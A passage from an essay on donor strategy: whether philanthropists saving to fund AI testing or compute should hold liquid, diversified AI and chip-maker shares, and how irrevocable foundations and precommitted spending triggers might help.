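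Some AI investments would be hard to turn into cash in time. In *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried*, an online discussion of Anthropic's early funding, an investor in the company wrote that "illiquidity is a big constraint to my philanthropy" and that investing in start-ups and giving away the gains doesn't work well if AGI arrives very soon. Listed shares are therefore better for a donor who wants to buy computing power at short notice. A mix of chip makers and AI companies also protects her better than one company's stock, since the price of computing power can rise even if that company fails.

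Donors who save for years may also change their minds about giving. Forethought discusses handing the money irrevocably to an independent foundation with a fixed purpose. That would stop donors from spending it on themselves, but the foundation would still need to recognise the right moment to spend and act quickly.

A large donor has the strongest case for holding some AI shares if she has already paid for tests, has an agreement with a developer for access to its models, and has decided in advance what would make her start spending. A small donor without these arrangements would probably do better to pay for the tests now. If she expects AI labour to become cheaper but doubts that AI shares will closely follow AI progress, she can hold a diversified portfolio instead while she waits.
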